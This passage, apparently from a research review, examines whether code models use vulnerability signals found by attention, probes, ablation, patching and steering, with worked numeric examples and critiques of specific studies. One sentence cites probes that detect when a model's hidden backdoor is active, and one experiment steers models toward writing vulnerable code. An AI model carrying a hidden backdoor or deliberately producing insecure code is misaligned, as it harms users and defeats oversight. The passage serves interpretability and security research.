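Two cases are weak evidence, and the larger studies can't settle the question because of how they treat missed flaws. LineVul's line rankings cover only flaws the model caught. Pintore and colleagues set the alignment of every missed flaw to zero, regardless of what the model attended to. *Dissecting the Black Box* uses only correct verdicts to look for important attention heads. Steenhoek and colleagues do not report alignment separately for right and wrong verdicts.

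The best test of whether attention to a flaw causes a model to detect it would be to increase that attention directly, without changing the prompt. Steenhoek and colleagues tried something close to this, using a method that gives chosen tokens more weight, but could not improve detection. They call the attempt naive and give no figures, so the evidence is weak, but it counts against the simple view that models miss flaws because they attend to other code. Overall, low attention to a flaw seems to accompany some misses but predict them poorly.

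The evidence is even thinner for whole vulnerability classes, because none of these studies reports attention to flawed lines by class. The code repository *LineVul* (2022) lists detection rates, such as 88% for CWE-119 (memory buffer errors), 90% for CWE-190 (integer overflow) and 85% for CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), but these are so close that they leave little difference for attention to explain. *Dissecting the Black Box* reports a difference between classes in the size of hidden states. Out-of-bounds writes stand out from safe code mainly in the second layer, and double frees (releasing the same memory twice) stand out again in layer 14. This difference could reflect the kind of code each class involves as much as the flaw itself.

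Some flaws, including many access-control flaws, consist of missing code, so the measured attention to the flaw depends on which line the annotator marks. A comparison between vulnerability classes would also need to allow for this, because a class with many such flaws could show low attention and a high miss rate without one causing the other.

A better test would compare the flaws a model caught with those it missed within a single vulnerability class. It would use AUROC to measure how well attention to the flawed line separates the two groups, after controlling for the line's length and position. Running the same model on the fixed versions would show whether the line attracts attention because of the flaw or would do so anyway. Even if attention passed that test, it could explain a miss only after someone has identified the flawed line.

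## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

Small open models probably don't use this information much, at least when they answer directly. In the six models that Cichoń and Dmitruk compared, probes ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly, while the yes/no logits stayed near chance. If the answer depended on the probe's signal in any consistent way, the logits should have ranked pairs better than that. This evidence is indirect, because other differences between the two versions in a pair could push the answer the opposite way and cancel the signal. A more direct test is to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Researchers have run such tests on language tasks and code generation, but the evidence on vulnerability verdicts is thin and lacks important controls.

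### How information can be present but unused

Researchers train a probe separately, after the model has been trained. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that the model's own task is not involved at that stage. The probe's accuracy depends on the hidden states and the labels, and would be the same if the model used none of the information the probe found.

Suppose a model's final hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a vulnerable function and −1 for its fixed version. The second reflects how dangerous the code looks in general, and is 3 for both versions. A probe that reads the first number ranks every pair correctly. But if the model's margin between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" equals the second number, the margin is 3 for both versions and the model flags both.

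Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that models store information their task doesn't require. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help, and others on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. They then trained probes to predict tense from the models' sentence vectors. For one typical model, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing gives 50%.

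Most of that information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the models started from random word vectors, both figures fell to between 63% and 64%, still above chance. In a simpler experiment, a model had to compare the first letters of two strings made of *a* and *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller models.

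Incidental storage seems even more likely in a language model trained on code. Whether a function has checked an index helps predict what comes next, perhaps an `else` or an error code. The model could therefore track such checks without connecting them to questions about vulnerabilities.

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes probes that detect, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a model's hidden backdoor is active. But explaining why a model missed a flaw, or correcting the mistake by changing the model's hidden states, requires knowing what the verdict depends on.

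### Removing what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by deleting the information and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, and take its direction *w*.
2. Remove the part of each hidden state that lies along *w*: *h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / |*w*|²)*w*
3. Train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest label.
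4. Let the model continue from the altered states, and compare its output with the original.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 1), then *h*·*w* is 7 and |*w*|² is 2, so the method subtracts 3.5 from both numbers in *h*. The result, (−0.5, 0.5), scores zero on that probe, as does every other state the method alters.

The comparison with random directions is needed because deleting anything from a hidden state can damage the model. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues give the deleted property back to the model as an extra input and retrain its last step. If performance recovers, the deletion probably removed little else of importance.

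The table shows the results of applying the method to BERT, an early language model that predicts words in a sentence. In this test, BERT can see the word it has to predict, and it gets the word right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
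| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe easily finds where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. The clearest evidence that the model uses a property is for coarse part of speech. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by only 4. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but that result is hard to interpret because deleting them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states. This destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

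The same model, with the same weights, can also make some use of a property in one task and none in another. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 0.6 to 1.1 points more than random deletion did. A code model might likewise use a signal about missing checks when it writes code but not when asked for a verdict.

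Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's output stays the same after a property is removed from its representations. Elazar and colleagues take it to suggest that the property contributes little, and Ravichander and colleagues would conclude that the model doesn't need it. Barez and colleagues object that the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. They are right that the model may still use the property, but Ravichander and colleagues' conclusion can also hold, because a model may use a signal that it doesn't need.

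A changed output is ambiguous too, because removing a direction also removes whatever correlates with it. For example, if deleting a vulnerability direction changed the verdicts, the reason could be that the model lost correlated information about length.

Deletion at one layer may also be incomplete. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can recover the deleted information from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

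The method is harder to apply to vulnerability verdicts than to BERT, because many models' verdicts are already close to chance and deleting a useful signal could hardly make them less accurate. The margin is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. In the two-number example, suppose the margin is the second number plus 0.2 times the first. The vulnerable version then has a margin of 3.2 and the fixed one 2.8. Deleting the first number makes both margins 3. Neither verdict changes, but the gap of 0.4 disappears, which shows that the signal had a small effect on the answer.

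### When a patch opens a new route

Instead of deleting information, researchers can copy it from one run into another, which is called activation patching. The interchange interventions that Campos and colleagues used are a form of it. Patching along a single direction *w* copies only the hidden state's position on that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can move the output towards that of the source run even when the model does not use *w*. Its smallest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third number plus twice the second. The output is therefore *x*, and it comes only from the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

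Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Copying the first number gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Copying the second changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. But patching along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the network never uses that direction. The patch transfers part of the difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to the second, which does but is normally 0.

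Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. In one task, a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops before naming the person to whom John is giving a bottle of milk. The model should continue with "Mary", and it relies partly on the order in which the two names first appeared. The researchers searched one layer's neurons for the direction that best reversed this order when patched. Patching that direction removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, yet patching all the neurons in that part of the layer raised the preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the rest of the model, the 47% effect fell to 14%.

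Makelov and colleagues also tested a direction in the hidden state after the same layer. It passed similar checks, and patching it was enough to reverse the preference on average. They consider hidden states less prone to the problem than the neurons inside a layer. This is somewhat reassuring for vulnerability research, since most of its probes read hidden states.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden state can make the "illusory" direction the genuine one and make the others look like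 the unused pair, but they add that doing this in a real model would mix the activations of separate components. The practical advice is the same either way: patch the whole component as well as the direction, and be suspicious if only the direction patch works.

A vulnerability probe has the same risk. It detects whatever differs between vulnerable and fixed code, whether or not later layers use it. If the probe's direction also happens to include a small component that later layers do use, shifting the model's activations far along that direction will change the verdict.

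### Ablating parts of Gemma

Of the studies considered here, *Dissecting the Black Box* reports the most detailed interventions on vulnerability verdicts. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann asked Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers, to judge 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. They then ablated parts of the model by replacing a layer's activations with their average or setting chosen neurons and attention heads to zero. Ablating layer 11 reduced the share of vulnerable functions that the model detected from 100% to 6%.

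The researchers ran the ablations only on functions that Gemma had judged correctly, so the starting figure is 100% by construction and doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Their percentages are consistent with 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the correct verdicts among the 236 functions of each kind, Gemma correctly identified only about 35% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the safe ones. This is an inference, since the researchers may have used only some of the correct verdicts.

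Testing an intervention only on verdicts that were correct exaggerates the damage, because those verdicts can only get worse. If an intervention reversed a random fifth of all verdicts, detection would fall from 100% to 80% among the flaws the model had caught. Among all 236 vulnerable functions, it would rise from 35% to about 41%, because more missed flaws than caught ones would have their verdicts reversed.

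The next table rearranges the results by how many functions the model flags, on the assumption that every verdict that stopped being correct changed to the opposite verdict. The net scores come from the unrounded rates.

| Part ablated | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Layer 6 | 28% | 5% | 22 |
| Layer 7 | 19% | 37% | −18 |
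| Layer 10 | 19% | 3% | 16 |
| Layer 11 | 6% | 35% | −29 |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 51% | 6% | 45 |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 62% | 5% | 57 |

Without layer 11, the model flags safe functions nearly six times as often as vulnerable ones, so it still distinguishes them, but in the wrong direction. The researchers describe this model as effectively blind to vulnerabilities, but a blind model would flag both kinds of function equally often. Some of the model's answers without layer 11 may also have been unusable. Without layer 6 or layer 10, the model instead calls most code safe.

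It isn't clear that layer 11 is special, either. The researchers ablated four layers, all chosen for their high activity, and each ablation did great damage. They report no results for other layers. They also report no comparison between the 20 neurons they chose in layer 7 and 20 random ones from that layer, and Elazar and colleagues' random directions show how much such a control can matter. The researchers appear to have chosen the 20 neurons using the same functions they then tested.

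### Does Gemma detect flaws by the absence of safe code?

The study's main claim is that Gemma has "safety detectors", attention heads that respond to safe patterns such as bounds checks, and that it flags code when they stay quiet. The evidence is a score for each head:

importance = (*m*_flagged − *m*_cleared) + ½(*H*_cleared − *H*_flagged)

Here *m* is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and *H* is the entropy of its weights, which is higher the more the head spreads its attention. "Flagged" and "cleared" refer to correct verdicts only. A negative score means the head concentrates more on safe code. The five top-ranked heads all have negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49.

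Length alone could produce such scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* tokens has a largest weight of 1/*n* and an entropy of ln *n*. If the flagged functions had 400 tokens and the cleared ones had 100, this head would score about −0.70 without detecting anything. A length ratio of about 2.6 would produce the top head's score of −0.49.

The study doesn't report a control for length, and another of its results suggests that the vulnerable functions were much longer. It counted 25,000 to 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable functions, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. A single hidden state in this model has only 2,304 numbers, so the counts almost certainly include values from many tokens. Between layers 6 and 15, vulnerable functions had three to five times as many active values as safe ones. The overall size of the hidden states hardly differed between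 the two groups from layer 4 to layer 23, as one might expect if the counts mostly reflected length.

The same doubt applies to the differences between vulnerability classes. Concurrency flaws, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, produced 70% more active values than memory-safety flaws. The researchers suggest that the model needs more computation to detect concurrency flaws. But only nine functions had these flaws, and those functions may have been longer.

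The ablations also count against detection by absence. If a head signals that code is safe, removing it should make the model flag more code. Removing the layer 0 head in the table, one of the five supposed safety detectors, had the opposite effect. The model missed more than a third of the flaws it had caught before and still cleared 95% of the safe functions. This doesn't decisively refute the theory, because setting a head to zero may not be equivalent to the head finding no safe code. But a model that flagged whatever it could not recognise as safe should also flag a lot of code, and if the inferred figures are right, Gemma flagged only about a fifth.

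The idea remains plausible. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe also seemed to respond to code that a fix adds. However, neither what a probe can read from hidden states nor the attention scores are evidence of how Gemma reaches its verdict.

### Changing a verdict with an average vector

One experiment in the Gemma study changed verdicts by moving hidden states in a chosen direction. The researchers averaged the model's activations on safe functions and injected that average while the model processed vulnerable functions it had flagged. This changed fewer than 20% of verdicts to "safe" in layers 0 to 9, but more than 45% at layer 14. Injecting the average of vulnerable functions into safe ones worked only at a much higher injection strength.

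This shows that the activations around layer 14 influence the verdict, but not that information about the flaw does. The experiment used correct verdicts, so the model had called every vulnerable function vulnerable, and it had called nearly all the safe functions safe. The injected average may therefore encode the model's decision, or a general tendency to answer "safe", instead of anything about the code. The experiment also didn't compare the injected average with a random vector of the same size.

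The model's mistakes could help separate information about vulnerability from the model's verdict. If the inferred figures are right, Gemma wrongly cleared 153 vulnerable functions and rightly cleared 222 safe ones. The verdict is the same in both groups, so the difference between their average activations would reflect the code and not the verdict. If injecting that difference made the model flag more functions than injecting a random vector did, it would be much better evidence that the verdict can draw on information about vulnerability, though the experiment would still need a control for length.

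### Steering the code a model writes

The best-known successes of this approach are in code generation. Yu and colleagues computed a correction for each of nine vulnerability classes and added it to Qwen2.5-Coder's hidden state as the model generated code. They tried four kinds of correction: the difference between the average secure and average vulnerable states, the direction of a linear probe, the direction of a probe fitted after PCA, and the output of a small neural network. They applied a correction only when a probe classified the current state as at risk, and reduced it as the program grew longer because repeated additions spoiled the output.

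They also tried pushing towards vulnerable code. Each cell of the table gives two figures for the share of programs without a CodeQL warning for the main classes, the first after pushing towards secure code and the second after pushing towards vulnerable code.

| Correction | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| Difference of averages | 84.7% / 78.8% | 84.0% / 75.5% | 88.5% / 87.1% |
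| Probe direction | 83.3% / 81.0% | 84.3% / 80.4% | 87.5% / 87.2% |
| Probe direction after PCA | 85.0% / 82.4% | 82.9% / 78.9% | 88.3% / 82.5% |
| Small neural network | 84.9% / 82.1% | 85.7% / 75.9% | 88.0% / 87.1% |

All four corrections helped the 7B model, by up to 8.9 points. The share of HumanEval problems it solved also rose slightly, from 79.9% to between 81% and 82%, so the corrections didn't improve security by breaking its programs. The security measure doesn't seem to count nonsense as secure either. When one faulty way of computing the PCA correction left the model unable to write reasonable code, the share counted as secure fell to 6%.

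The other two models gained at most 1.2 points. For both, steering towards secure code along the probe's own direction made the code slightly less secure. The 14B model had the most accurate probe of the three and the smallest gain from steering, although it also had the least room to improve. A direction that separates vulnerable from secure code well evidently does not always change what the model writes.

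The 7B results are also odd because pushing towards vulnerable code raised security, by 3.6 points along the probe direction and by 2.1 with the PCA version. Yu and colleagues suggest that the nine corrections partly cancelled because they were all added at once when pushing this way. Another possibility is that almost any moderate disturbance makes this model's code a little safer, perhaps by moving it away from a common insecure habit. Random vectors of the same size would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include any. The difference in security between pushing towards secure code and pushing towards vulnerable code is less open to this objection, since random disturbance should affect both. For the 7B model, this difference ranges from 3.9 to 9.8 points, though the two pushes also differed in when and how they applied the corrections.

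Yan and Yao's interventions, which greatly reduced unsafe deserialisation in Llama's programs, are further evidence that some directions related to security influence what models write. Neither result shows that the same directions influence a model's verdict on whether code is vulnerable. When a model writes code, a small shift can determine which of two tokens comes next, such as a safe call or an unsafe one. To reach a verdict, the model must detect what finished code lacks and connect it with the word "vulnerable". Without steering, the 7B model wrote secure code 77% of the time, but its verdicts on existing code were no better than chance.

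### A test on verdicts

Adding a fixed vector to the hidden states can change many verdicts without making the model any better at judging code. In the example with margins of 3.2 and 2.8, a vector that lowers the first number by 20 lowers both margins by 4, to −0.8 and −1.2. Both verdicts change from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable", so the two versions still get the same verdict. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so the two margins may not fall by exactly the same amount, but a change in the flag rate is still the first effect to expect from steering. A study that reported only how many flagged functions became cleared would not show whether the model had become better at separating vulnerable code from safe code.

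Patching between a function and its fix is more informative, because it transfers only the difference between them. In the example, replacing the vulnerable version's first number with the fixed version's lowers the margin from 3.2 to 2.8, which is the entire original gap. If the verdict did not depend on that number, the margin would not change.

Pairs on which the model gives different verdicts are the most useful, because there is a difference to explain. Qwen3-8B gave enough of these in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, where it got 207 of 1,000 pairs right and reversed the verdicts on another 112. A researcher could fit a vulnerability direction on other projects, patch it in both groups, and compare the change in margin with the changes from patching random directions, a code-length direction, and the whole hidden state. If the vulnerability direction accounted for much of the gap in the correct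 pairs and little in the reversed ones, the model would be using the signal when it judges correctly and relying on something else when it reverses the verdicts.

Qwen3-8B gave those verdicts after writing out its reasoning, which complicates the test because a patch at the end of the prompt can also change the reasoning that follows. Asking for a one-word verdict avoids this problem but probably leaves fewer pairs on which the two answers differ. Repeating the test within each vulnerability class would show whether a model fails to use the signal more often for the classes it misjudges most. If it does, that would explain those errors. The Gemma study doesn't break its ablations down by class.
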